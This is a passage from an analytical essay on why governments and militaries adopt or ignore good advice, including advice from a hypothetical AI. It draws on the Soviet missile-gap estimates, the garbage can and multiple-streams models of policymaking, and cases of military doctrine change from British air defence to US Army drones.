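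| September 1961 | 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | 75–125 | 250 |

The February figures come from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and the August forecasts for 1963 from *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, both State Department documents. The August forecasts for 1961 come from a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last estimates from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). For comparison, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* put the number operational in October 1963 at 105–120. Every forecast for 1963 made in 1960 was too high, and the Air Force's were the furthest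 off.

The Air Force owned America's bombers and land-based ICBMs, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for buying more of both. Its Strategic Air Command pushed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to Gresham, a popular historian. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same defence budget, and the Navy was also developing missiles for submarines, so both benefited when a low estimate of the Soviet force weakened the Air Force's case. The CIA bought no missiles, and its main stake was probably in producing an estimate that the rest of the government would accept. In August 1960 its estimate fell between those of the services.

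These motives are inferred, because the estimates record only the arguments each agency gave. The Air Force argued that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would build whatever that required. The Army treated the lack of identified launch sites as evidence that few existed. The CIA thought this absence of evidence proved little, because American intelligence could see so little of the Soviet Union.

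The accusation of bad faith can also go too far, because all the agencies made the same large mistake at first. Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, names the Air Force's intelligence chief, James Walsh, as the worst of those who exploited the scare to raise budgets, and notes that in November 1959 he predicted 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1960. The joint estimate three months later also gave 50, and neither the Army nor the Navy dissented from that number. Howard Stoertz, who wrote the CIA's history, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that the services' differences had not emerged right at the beginning.

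Interests seem to explain the differences between the figures better than the error they shared. The services differed in the expected direction on other weapons too. In February 1960 the Air Force forecast 200 Soviet heavy bombers for mid-1964, the joint estimate was 120, and the Army forecast 75. By the CIA's account the agencies shared all their evidence, so they were not working from different information. The study of Cold War crises found the opposite pattern, perhaps because these estimates were routine forecasts several years ahead and budgets depended on them.

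In June 1961 the agencies still read the same evidence in opposite ways. The joint text in CIA (1961) listed about a dozen areas that might contain launch sites, without confirming or ruling out any of them. The Air Force saw reasonably good evidence for six and was considering more than twenty others. The Army and Navy doubted that even the two best-supported candidates, both in the north-west, had been operational at the start of 1960.

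Satellites then changed the argument. Spy planes could photograph only narrow strips of the Soviet Union, and according to Stoertz, the United States could not search the whole country until 1961. In early September, Cabell (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, told the White House that the agencies' figures ran from "a few" to 125, and that a range of 50–100 was probably too high. Later that month the new joint estimate cut the number to 10–25. Analysts had identified missile bases in the field for the first time, and had good coverage of more than half the territory where such bases were likely. Many suspected areas turned out to be empty, and two of the five confirmed or possible bases were in places nobody had suspected.

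The new evidence included photographs and information from the Soviet test range, and popular histories also credit Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West. The Air Force still disagreed, putting the current force at about 50 and expecting 250 by mid-1963, twice the top of the joint range. But the gap between the highest and lowest figures for 1961 had shrunk from 150 to about 40.

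### Advice that is too good to dispute

The government had received nearly correct advice well before the photographs. According to a history published by the Defense Department, a small group from the three services, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed the evidence in early 1960. In April it concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union. The group's chairman, an Army major, briefed the director of the CIA in person. The joint estimate at the time projected 35 missiles on launchers by that summer and 140–200 a year later.

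The government responded by making the working group permanent. In August the Army and Navy cut their forecast for mid-1961 from about 140 to 50, while the CIA and the Air Force barely changed theirs. The joint estimate did not fall to a realistic level until seventeen months after the group reported.

A superhuman AI in 1960 might have reached the group's conclusion sooner and with better reasons, but its answer would also have helped the Army and Navy and hurt the Air Force. Officials tend to discount an answer when they notice whom it helps, and they are sometimes right to do so. In this case, however, the low figures were the closest to the truth, even though they served the interests of the services that gave them.

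The photographs were more persuasive because people from rival agencies could count the launch pads in the same picture. An AI's advice has this advantage only where others can check it. In 1960 an AI could probably have helped most by working out which stretches of Soviet railway to photograph first, since the first Soviet ICBMs were so bulky that their bases had to be near railways. For the refit, it might suggest that the four ministries agree in advance on twenty schools, how to measure the air in them, and what result would settle the matter.

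Evidence that nobody can dispute may only shift the argument to another question. After September 1961 the Air Force could no longer defend its estimate of 200 Soviet missiles, but it could still defend a forecast of 250 in two years' time, because satellite photographs could not disprove a forecast. If the AI proved how many sick days the refit would save, the finance ministry could accept the figure but object to the heating bills, and the education ministry could accept it but ask for more time. Better figures might even sharpen the conflict, since the finance ministry would learn exactly how much it was paying for savings that would appear in the health ministry's budget.

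### Access to the AI itself

In 2026 American agencies took opposite positions on the AI company Anthropic. The conflict began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that on 2 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described Anthropic and the government as "in tune together". The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, posted that the company was still a designated risk.

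Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, reported in June that agencies were clamouring for new AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos model, while the White House stayed silent after failing to ban the company's products. The Energy Department's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude, and the Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July.

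The positions of the two departments fit Model III quite well, since Commerce promotes American business and the Pentagon wants full control of the tools it uses. But the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos. In August a federal judge cited this use in concluding that the government's security concerns about Anthropic were not sincere. The Pentagon was also in a lawsuit, which gave Michael a reason to insist on the designation whatever he thought of the company. The judge had struck down one designation a week before the post, but Anthropic's challenge to another designation, made under a different law, was still before an appeals court.

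So far these officials have argued about access to Mythos, not about anything it recommended. Access could still shape later arguments about AI advice. An agency that can consult a superhuman adviser when its rivals cannot will bring better arguments to meetings, and its rivals will have good reason to wonder which of the AI's answers the agency left out.

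## Recommendations that no organization owns: the garbage can model

Agencies bargain over a recommendation only if at least one of them cares what happens to it. The health ministry might like the ventilation refit but not enough to ask other ministries for a favour, and they might have no view until someone asks them to pay. Such a recommendation can fail even if nobody opposes it. England's working group on indoor air seems to have simply stopped meeting.

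Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, offered a theory of such cases, based mainly on studies of universities. Their theory is about "organized anarchies", organizations whose members have inconsistent goals, only partly understand how their organization works, and drift in and out of decisions. They thought the label fitted part of what almost any organization does.

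In the garbage can model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice arrive separately. An occasion for choice is any moment when people expect the organization to decide something, such as signing a contract or setting a budget. It is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have while it is open. A solution can exist long before anyone has a problem for it, as when a firm buys a computer and then looks for things to do with it. Timing therefore largely determines which solution gets attached to which problem.

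A decision can come about in three ways. In a decision by resolution, people work on the problems attached to an occasion until they have solved them. In a decision by oversight, they decide quickly, before any problem has become attached. In a decision by flight, the problems that were holding up the decision move to another occasion, and people decide without solving them. A cabinet decides by flight when it finally passes a schools budget because the argument about stale air has moved to the building code.

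### The simulation

Cohen and colleagues simulated the idea with a computer program. Each run lasts twenty periods and has ten occasions, ten decision-makers and twenty problems. In each of the first ten periods, one occasion opens and two problems arrive. Together, the decision-makers have 5.5 units of energy per period. The program multiplies this by a "solution coefficient" between 0 and 1, which represents how good the available solutions are. A coefficient of 0.6 leaves them 3.3 useful units per period, or 66 over the run.

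Each problem takes 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units of energy to solve, depending on the run, so all twenty take 22, 44 or 66. In principle there is always enough energy to solve them all. An occasion produces a decision once the total energy people have put into it covers the total required by the problems attached to it. In every period the program sends each problem and each decision-maker to whichever open occasion is closest to a decision.

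Access rules determine which problems can attach to which occasions. Under open access, any problem can attach to any occasion. Under hierarchical access, important problems can attach to many occasions, and only the most important problems can attach to the most important occasions. Under specialized access, each problem can attach to just one occasion. The same three patterns govern which people can take part in which decisions. The program also varies whether important people have more energy than others, less, or the same amount. With the three levels of difficulty, that makes 81 kinds of organization. The program ran each kind with four different orders of arrival, for 324 runs.

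On average, a run ended with one of the ten occasions undecided and 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. The table gives the share of choices that solved any problem.

| Energy each problem takes | Open access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| 2.2 | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
| 3.3 | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All | 26% | 37% | 58% | 40% |

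In the garbage can model, barely half of the choices solved any problems even when people had three times the energy they needed. Organizations that combined open access with specialized decision-makers made nearly every decision but solved almost no problems. Important choices solved problems less often than minor ones. Where the rules ranked choices by importance, people decided by flight or oversight 86% of the important ones that opened early, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones. If that is right, a cabinet meeting may be a worse place for the refit than a minor committee on school maintenance.

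Specialized access looks best in the table, but it left problems waiting longer to be attached to a decision. Cohen and colleagues called this latency, when some part of the organization recognizes a problem but nobody thinks it belongs in any open decision. Indoor air in England fits this description well.

### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose five officials each give one unit of energy a week to school buildings. Multiplying by a coefficient of 0.6 gives three useful units a week, and each problem takes two. Any problem or official can go to any open occasion, and a new occasion starts with no problems or officials attached.

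| Week | What opens or arrives | Where problems and officials go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The schools budget opens; damp, unsafe fire doors and high heating bills arrive | All to the budget | 3 of the 6 units needed; no decision |
| 2 | A review of the building code opens | All to the review | Budget decided by flight; review has 3 of 6 units |
| 3 | Nothing | All stay at the review | 6 of 6 units; review solves all three problems |
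| 4 | The maintenance contract comes up | Officials to the contract; no problems left | Contract signed by oversight |
| 5 | Stale air arrives | Nothing is open | Stale air unsolved |

In week 2, the budget still needs three units. The empty review would need only two if the damp problem moved there, so the program moves it. The program makes the same calculation for the other two problems and moves them too, which leaves the review as crowded as the budget was. The officials follow because the review, when empty, looks closest to a decision.

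Raising the coefficient to 1 gives the officials perfect solutions and five useful units a week. In week 1 they put five units into the budget, one short of a decision. In week 2 the problems stay with the budget because it is nearly finished, but the officials move to the empty review and decide it by oversight. They return to the budget in week 3 and solve the three problems, the same week as before. They sign the contract in week 4, and stale air again arrives when no choice is open.

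If stale air had arrived in week 4 instead, it would have attached to the maintenance contract, and the officials would have solved it that week even with the poorer solutions. Arriving a week earlier would therefore have helped more than perfect advice. The example is designed to show this effect, and in other arrangements better solutions do get more problems solved. But in this model even a perfect adviser can only raise the coefficient from 0.6 to 1, which increases useful energy by two-thirds.

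### Does the program match the theory?

In week 2 of the example, the budget passed with nobody in the room because the energy the officials had spent in week 1 still counted, and it was enough once the problems had left. Critics listed this among the faults of the original program. In *Recycling the Garbage Can*, Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) reran the code and found that its agents moved in lockstep, which they considered incompatible with a theory about loosely connected streams. They also thought the verbal theory was too weak a foundation for scientific progress.

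Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, detail the objections to the model's computer program. In the program, all the problems and all the people move together to one occasion at a time. When problems leave an occasion, which the model calls a flight, none remain, so people cannot solve an easy problem once the hard ones have gone. Solutions, one of the model's four streams, exist only as a number that multiplies everyone's energy. According to Fioretti and Lomi, Olsen replied that the program worked this way to convey how members of an organization keep meeting the same problems without solving them.

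That reply concedes too much. If the programmers built the pattern into the model, its appearance in the output is no evidence that organizations produce it. The table may show the same problem. Under open access, the share of choices that solved something falls from 38% to 4% and then rises to 35% as problems get harder, which is hard to interpret as a fact about organizations.

Fioretti and Lomi therefore built a new version in which people, problems, solutions and occasions are separate objects that wander at random and interact when they meet. Five of the eight original findings survived. Most decisions still solved nothing, and important occasions still solved less than minor ones. People also kept meeting the same problems, although nobody had programmed them to. About 63% of their encounters with problems were repeats, compared with about 15% of their encounters with solutions.

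The first of these results is less impressive than it looks, because a person, an occasion and a solution will meet by chance more often than the same three plus a problem. The new version also reversed a finding about how to organize decisions, so neither version is a sound basis for redesigning a ministry. In the original, restricting each problem to particular occasions tended to reduce the number of problems left unsolved, but in the new version it sharply increased that number.

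Evidence on whether people behave as the 1972 program assumes is mixed. Glynn, Greve and Rao's *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* describes a laboratory experiment in which people went to the occasion closest to a decision 57% of the time, as the program assumes, and to the one furthest from a decision 34% of the time. Assigning people at random solved more problems than either the program's rule or the subjects' own choices. In a study of open-source software, programmers crowded onto bugs that had already attracted other programmers, while hard problems attracted fewer programmers.

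Two of the critics, Bendor and Shotts, later built their own versions of the model in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (2012). They found that behaviour could be chaotic in the short run and still follow predictable patterns, which depended on how far people's preferences conflicted, what they attended to and how often they made mistakes. Patterns in timing emerged in only one of their models, and only when people's preferences also gave the process some order. So timing is probably best treated as an addition to bargaining between agencies. It matters most where the agencies' preferences are weak, as they are for the refit.

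### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon adapted the garbage can model to American national policymaking in 1984. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes his version as a framework for situations where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. The framework has three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think government should deal with. The policy stream contains proposals, and the politics stream includes elections, the public mood and changes of minister.

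Specialists develop the proposals in the policy stream. In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon describes researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts trying out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings. They revise a proposal after each reaction and present it again, often for years. Kingdon called this "softening up". Commissions also add to the stock of waiting proposals.

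A major change becomes possible when the three streams meet, a moment Kingdon called a window of opportunity. People are paying attention to a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and politicians have a reason to adopt it. Windows close quickly, usually before anyone could design a policy from scratch. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States changed its aviation security faster and more extensively than ever before, but earlier disasters, such as the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, had already brought all of the issues to politicians' attention.

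The framework's weakness is that almost any outcome fits it, because a historian can attribute a law's passage to an open window and its failure to a closed one. It is more useful for its claim that policymakers have more problems than attention or resources, so only some problems reach the agenda. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from the same premise four decades later.

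A more orderly legislature would not necessarily use advice better. *Adaptive Rationality, Garbage Cans, and the Policy Process* (2021) contrasts the US Congress of the 1960s and 1970s, which looked chaotic but passed a historic amount of legislation, with the more hierarchical and far less productive Congress of the early 2000s. Much else changed between those periods, including how far apart the parties were, so the comparison can't establish that disorder helped, but it is evidence against assuming that disorder is always a filter.

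### A thousand times as many good solutions

Suppose an AI multiplies the supply of good proposals by a thousand while the prime minister and cabinet have the same hours as before.

Openings become much easier to use. Suppose each proposal suits one opening in a thousand. A government with ten proposals on file has a suitable one about 1% of the time, and a government with ten thousand almost always has one. When a bad winter closes schools, a costed plan for refitting them is ready that morning, with a version for each likely budget. This is a large gain, because many openings close while officials are still drafting.

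With more proposals, the government can also be choosier. If proposals vary evenly in value from 0 to 100 and the cabinet has time for ten a month, the ten it considers will average 50 when only ten arrive. If a hundred arrive and someone picks the best ten, the average is about 95, and with ten thousand it is above 99.9. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase, although the benefit would keep growing if a few proposals were worth vastly more than the rest. All of it depends on someone sorting the proposals without using the cabinet's time. The AI could do that well, assuming its judgement is correct, but the cabinet would then never see the proposals it had left out.

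Without sorting, more proposals can make things worse. Glynn and colleagues model the garbage can as a queue in which staff work out solutions and a manager approves them. Arrivals are unpredictable and some cases take much longer than others, so a backlog forms even when the manager can keep up on average. If the manager can approve μ proposals a month and λ arrive, the average time from reaching the manager's desk to approval is

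1 / (μ − λ) months.

Suppose a prime minister's office can approve ten proposals a month and receives nine. Approval takes one month on average. If drafting takes five months before that, an AI that drafts instantly cuts the whole process from six months to one. But if easier drafting leads ministries to submit 9.9 proposals a month instead of nine, approval takes ten months, longer than the whole process took before the AI. At ten or more a month, the backlog grows without limit, and a thousandfold increase in submissions would add nearly nine thousand unread proposals every month.

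A real office would instead throw most of the recommendations away. Glynn and colleagues show that dropping old problems, or refusing new ones when the queue is full, speeds up an organization but reduces how much it solves. A correct recommendation can be ignored this way even if everyone behaves reasonably.

Leaders can delegate, so their hours are not quite fixed in practice. In the queue model, letting staff act without the manager's approval shortens the wait, but they may act on goals the manager doesn't share. Delegation works well for a recommendation that falls within one agency's job. The refit, however, needs four ministries to agree, and settling disagreements between ministries is among the hardest tasks for a prime minister to delegate.

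### What an entrepreneur adds

In this literature, a policy entrepreneur is someone who puts time and energy into promoting a new policy. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* describes them as energetic people who work with others in and around government. They may be ministers, officials or outsiders. Kingdon, as quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

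Suppose a junior health official takes up the refit. The official has a reason to care about it and time to work on it, but the refit still has no owner, because the official has no money and no authority over schools. Knowing that the maintenance contract comes up in week 4, the official gets stale air onto the agenda in time. While the refit is in the queue, the official can settle the education ministry's objections so that the prime minister spends ten minutes on the decision instead of a morning.

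The official will also have to keep changing the reason for the refit. Peter Levine's *in defense of institutions as “garbage cans”* describes an advocate of community service who argues for it first as good for democracy, then as job training, then as a way to teach social and emotional skills. Levine sees no harm in this if the projects have some merit, and thinks institutions benefit from committed advocates for a range of plausible ideas.

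But the new reason can change the policy's aim. If fuel prices jump, the official might present the refit as a way to recover heat from stale air, and the energy ministry might agree to pay for it. The ministry would then judge the refit by how much fuel it saved, and the cheapest way to save fuel in a ventilated classroom is to turn the ventilation down.

It is hard to know how much difference entrepreneurs make, because accounts of them tend to start with a policy change and work backwards, which makes it easy to miss those who waited years for an opening that never came. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, and Power to Persuade takes this to mean that their surroundings matter more than their actions, at least in a political system as large as the American one. In a smaller one, such as a single ministry's school-buildings team, a persistent official may be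 able to create an opening.

If a window does open, the official may do best to ask for a law that refits only a few hundred schools but makes one minister responsible for the rest and gives that minister a budget. Such a law would still work after the official had changed jobs. A law that ordered the whole refit and left it to four ministries would probably need the same official, or someone like them, at every later stage.

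## Military doctrine and change imposed from outside the services

Advice on how an army should fight has an obvious owner, unlike the ventilation refit, which has none. The army has the authority, the soldiers and most of the money. But it already has a settled view of how to fight, called its doctrine, and it trains, buys equipment and promotes officers according to that doctrine. Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), describes doctrines by whether they are offensive, defensive or meant to deter, how well they fit the government's political aims, and how innovative they are.

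Suppose an AI correctly advises an army to rely much less on tanks and much more on drones. The army could buy the drones within a year or two. But its instructors teach tank warfare, its exercises are built around tanks, and many of the generals who would have to approve the change earned their rank by commanding tanks. If the army changes only its equipment, the drones will sit in storage because nobody has practised using them. If it trains drone crews but rarely promotes them, the ambitious ones will transfer to tanks.

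The political scientist Stephen Rosen said military organizations have difficulty changing because "they are designed not to change", as quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation*. This design makes sense because soldiers under fire need to know what the unit beside them will do, and an army seldom gets to try a new idea in a real war before depending on it.

### Who makes doctrine change

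Posen holds that military services left to themselves keep their doctrine, and that civilians usually let them. When a foreign threat grows, civilian leaders examine the services more closely and make them change. Civilians rarely know enough to design a new doctrine, so they rely on mavericks, officers who disagree with their own service and can tell ministers what to ask for.

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen argued that civilians have little influence on military innovation. In his view, change comes from respected senior officers who develop a new idea of how their service will win, then create a path to promotion for young officers who practise it. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) notes that on Rosen's account this often takes decades, because the young officers have to rise through the ranks.

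Leaders can sometimes speed this up by changing who decides on promotions. The US Army twice passed over Colonel H. R. McMaster, who had written a book blaming military leaders for their part in the Vietnam War. According to CIMSEC, a forum on naval affairs, contemporary accounts suggest that McMaster became a general only because the Army brought David Petraeus back from commanding in Iraq to chair the 2008 promotion board.

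Deborah Avant, in *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994), added that civilians often disagree with one another. An American president shares control of the armed forces with Congress, so a service that dislikes the president's orders can look to Congress for support. A British cabinet normally controls Parliament, so officers have fewer places to appeal. Kimberly Marten Zisk's *Engaging the Enemy* (1993) studied the Soviet armed forces and found that officers watch foreign doctrine closely and may change their own in response, even when no civilian has told them to.

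These theories imply different approaches for an AI with good advice. Posen's theory suggests persuading the minister and finding a maverick officer, while Rosen's suggests the AI would do better to persuade the generals and then wait a long time. Agreement between the president and Congress matters more in Avant's account. Zisk's theory suggests showing the generals what a rival army is doing.

In 2006, Adam Grissom sorted research on military innovation into four schools. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin 2017) summarizes them as explaining change by relations between civilians and officers, rivalry between services, rivalry between branches of one service, and culture. Grissom complained that all four mostly looked at change from the top down. Researchers then produced many studies of soldiers improvising in Iraq and Afghanistan. Griffin reports the finding that units that solve a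 problem well on their own may reduce the pressure on the whole army to learn from it.

Magula's *The Innovation Gamble* (2026) examines whether military changes last by comparing eight peacetime innovations. They include British and German tank warfare between the world wars and the US Army's Pentomic divisions, which the Army designed in the 1950s for nuclear battlefields and soon abandoned. The innovations that lasted came from organizations that tested the idea first and had unified control over equipment, organization and ways of fighting. The pattern held in all eight cases, but the sample is small and Magula chose it. The finding also gives a service a respectable reason to resist advice. A general who demands trials before reorganizing the army may be protecting its tanks, but may also be preventing a reorganization that the army would soon abandon.

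### British air defence

After the First World War, most airmen thought that nobody could stop a large bombing raid. In the words of the politician Stanley Baldwin, "the bomber will always get through". The Royal Air Force (RAF) therefore spent most of its money on bombers, hoping that the threat of retaliation would deter an attack. The evidence at the time supported the airmen's view. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* notes that Britain had used 200 fighters and 450 guns against German bombers in that war, but these caused less than a third of the bombers' losses.

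By 1940 Britain had an air defence good enough to defeat the German air force in the Battle of Britain. People inside and outside the military services each drove part of the change.

| Year | Step | Who drove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | The RAF forms a command to defend Britain against air attack | The cabinet and the RAF, worried about French bombers |
| 1935 | A committee under the chemist Henry Tizard seeks new methods, and radar trials begin | Scientists at the Air Ministry, the department that ran the RAF |
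| 1936 | Fighter Command starts work under Hugh Dowding | The RAF, with the government's approval |
| 1937 | A spending review recommends putting fighters before bombers | Thomas Inskip, the minister coordinating defence |
| 1938 | The government cuts bomber production and builds more fighters | The cabinet, over objections from the RAF |

Many in the RAF disliked Inskip's recommendation. One airman quoted in The Strategy Bridge said the belief in attack had "religious force", with Bomber Command as its priesthood. Inskip recommended fighters largely because they cost less than bombers and took less time to build. The government thus adopted the right policy partly for reasons unrelated to whether fighters could find the bombers.

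Finding the bombers was the harder problem, and radar solved only part of it. The coastal stations faced out to sea, so human observers had to track the bombers once they were over land. Neighbouring stations often reported the same aircraft in slightly different places, so staff in a "filter room" combined the reports into one track. Controllers then telephoned the airfields and guided the fighters by radio. Tizard's committee ran interception trials and helped develop the filtering, while Dowding made sure RAF officers worked closely with the scientists.

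Radar was useful only if the rest of the air defence system worked quickly. Suppose radar detects bombers 80 miles away flying at 240 miles an hour, which gives the defenders 20 minutes. If the warning takes 4 minutes to reach a squadron, take-off takes 3 and the climb takes 10, the pilots have 3 minutes left to find the enemy. If the warning takes 8 minutes, they arrive a minute late even if the radar works perfectly. If an AI had given the RAF a perfect radar design in 1930, the RAF would still have needed, among other things, a fast way to pass warnings to squadrons.

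Posen credits civilians. In his account, German rearmament alarmed the cabinet, ministers overruled the bomber enthusiasts, and Dowding served as their maverick. Rosen gives more credit to the RAF, which had worked on air defence since the First World War and already had observers, plotting tables and telephone lines when radar arrived. The dates mostly support Rosen on the system, because Fighter Command and the radar trials both preceded Inskip's review, but they support Posen on the number of fighters, since the RAF would probably not have chosen to buy so many.

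Dowding doesn't fit either theory neatly. He had been the RAF's head of research and development, so he was unusually well placed for a maverick. But many officers considered research a dead end, and in 1936 the RAF passed him over for its top job. This doesn't fit well with Rosen's idea that senior officers open a path to promotion, although a separate Fighter Command did create senior posts for officers who believed in fighters.

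### Kennedy and counterinsurgency

President Kennedy took office in 1961 believing that communist guerrillas in poor countries would be a growing threat. He wanted the US Army to learn counterinsurgency, which means defeating guerrillas largely by protecting the population and winning its cooperation. In January 1962 he set up a group of senior officials, including his brother Robert, to oversee the effort. That June he told graduating cadets at West Point that this type of war required a wholly different kind of training.

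The Army complied in ways that were easy to count. It published manuals, added hours of instruction to its courses and greatly expanded the Special Forces, its small units for guerrilla warfare. But its chief of staff, George Decker, told Kennedy that any good soldier could handle guerrillas. In *The Army and Vietnam* (1986), Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer, argued that most of the Army's training and organization stayed the same. The Army then fought in Vietnam much as it had prepared to fight in Europe, sending large units with heavy firepower to find and destroy enemy forces.

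On Posen's theory this should have worked, since a determined president saw a rising threat and had mavericks in the Special Forces. The Army, however, was more worried about Soviet tanks in Germany. Avant argued that its focus on Europe had served it well with Congress, so displeasing the president was less risky than displeasing civilian leaders would have been in Britain. Officers who specialized in guerrilla warfare also had little prospect of promotion. The Special Forces did not become a separate branch with their own career path until 1987.

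The Army accepted other advice from the same administration. In April 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told it to take a bold new look at moving troops by air. A board of officers under General Hamilton Howze recommended whole divisions built around helicopters, and by 1965 one of them was fighting in Vietnam. Rosen uses this as one of his main examples because senior officers had been promoting Army aviation since the 1950s and had sent promising colonels to learn to fly. Helicopters also let the Army fight the large battles it wanted at a faster pace.

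Kennedy's advice may have been wrong, though, so the case is imperfect evidence about good advice. Harry Summers, another officer, argued in *On Strategy* (1982) that the United States had paid too much attention to guerrillas and too little to North Vietnam's regular army. The case was also an early test, since Kennedy was president for less than three years.

### Gates's separate channels

Robert Gates, who became defence secretary in December 2006, had a narrower aim. Roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq, and vehicles with V-shaped hulls, known as MRAPs, deflected the blast. Marines in Iraq had asked for more than a thousand of them in early 2005, but the Marine Corps decided to rely on armoured Humvees. The services had little reason to spend their own budgets on heavy vehicles they might not want after the war.

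In 2007 Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority and set up a task force that reported to him. Congress provided extra money, so the services didn't have to give up other programs to pay for them. The Pentagon eventually bought more than 20,000. Gates set up a similar task force in 2008 to get more surveillance drones to the war zones, after complaining publicly that getting the Air Force to send them was like pulling teeth.

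A separate channel works quickly because it avoids the people who object, but for the same reason it does little to change their minds. When the wars wound down, the Army disposed of many of its MRAPs and went back to preparing for other kinds of war. The drones stayed in use longer, and the Air Force created a career field for their pilots, although for years it promoted them at lower rates than other officers. The decision to buy MRAPs is also disputed. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan found no clear evidence that the vehicles saved more lives than armoured Humvees. The Pentagon contested this finding.

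The Pentagon tried something similar in 2023 with Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that Replicator had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. It had no budget of its own and used the services' money. In return, the services required it to use their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers chose what to buy. Most of what arrived was one model of exploding drone that cost about $100,000, while most of the disposable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. The two officials who described this to Steckler had worked on Replicator, so they had some reason to blame the services, but Replicator did differ sharply from the MRAPs, which had their own money.

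### The US Army and drones

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, traces how the same branch that had championed helicopters treated drones. In Iraq in 2006 the Army paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and the brigade's commander put the success rate of missions at up to 95%, compared with 80% for either alone. From 2014 the Army experimented with pairing Apaches with an ageing drone, the Shadow, but only as a stopgap for the scout helicopters it was retiring. It used the Shadow to observe for the Apache pilots, and some units went to war without their Shadows. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's own squadron the best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and it kept the program until 2025.

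The routines that turn a new order into the nearest existing program seem to have caused much of this, but interests mattered too. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre argued against buying many more drones because they would start to take away from crewed aircraft.

AI has made the choice more pressing. Pilots still fly most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control, and jamming often cuts the link. Cheap AI modules, which one Ukrainian firm sells for about $300, can then keep the drone on course to its target. According to estimates Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would therefore need to launch one or two drones, instead of five to ten, to get one to its target.

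Ukraine changed its doctrine during the war. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the first drones came from individual units and hobbyists, and senior commanders initially looked down on them. In February 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military. A Small Wars Journal article treats this wartime change as a challenge to Rosen's view that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime.

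In November 2025 the US Army told an infantry battalion in Europe to study dedicated drone units, including Ukraine's, and report the lessons. In April and May 2026, about 3,500 American soldiers trained in Germany against a force that included Ukrainian drone operators, who reportedly did far better than the Americans. In August the Army decided to end the experiment and return the battalion to its old mission, as Sampson (2026) reported in *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe*. The Army's acting chief, General Christopher LaNeve, had just stressed "the fundamentals of Soldiering" in a statement. Daniel Driscoll, the civilian Army secretary and a prominent supporter of drones, resigned the same month.

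In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* (2026), the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz offers explanations for this other than the Army defending its doctrine. LaNeve was undoing many of his predecessor's decisions, and the Army was moving away from Europe anyway. Ukrainian crews also had more than four years of practice that no American unit could match.

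*How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance issued in October under LaNeve's name, called for robots, autonomous systems and AI to reach U.S. Army units "at scale". It also called soldiers the Army's "decisive advantage" and organized land warfare around four elements, none of them specific to autonomous systems. The guidance could reflect a real change, or it could repeat the 1960s, when the Army also published the right words but didn't really change.

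Outsiders have meanwhile pushed harder for change. In 2024 some in Congress wanted a separate drone corps, but the Army's undersecretary objected that it would disrupt the Army's plans (Albon, 2024, *Drone corps proposal would disrupt US Army plans, says undersecretary*). In June 2026 senators proposed something larger, a robot warfare command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

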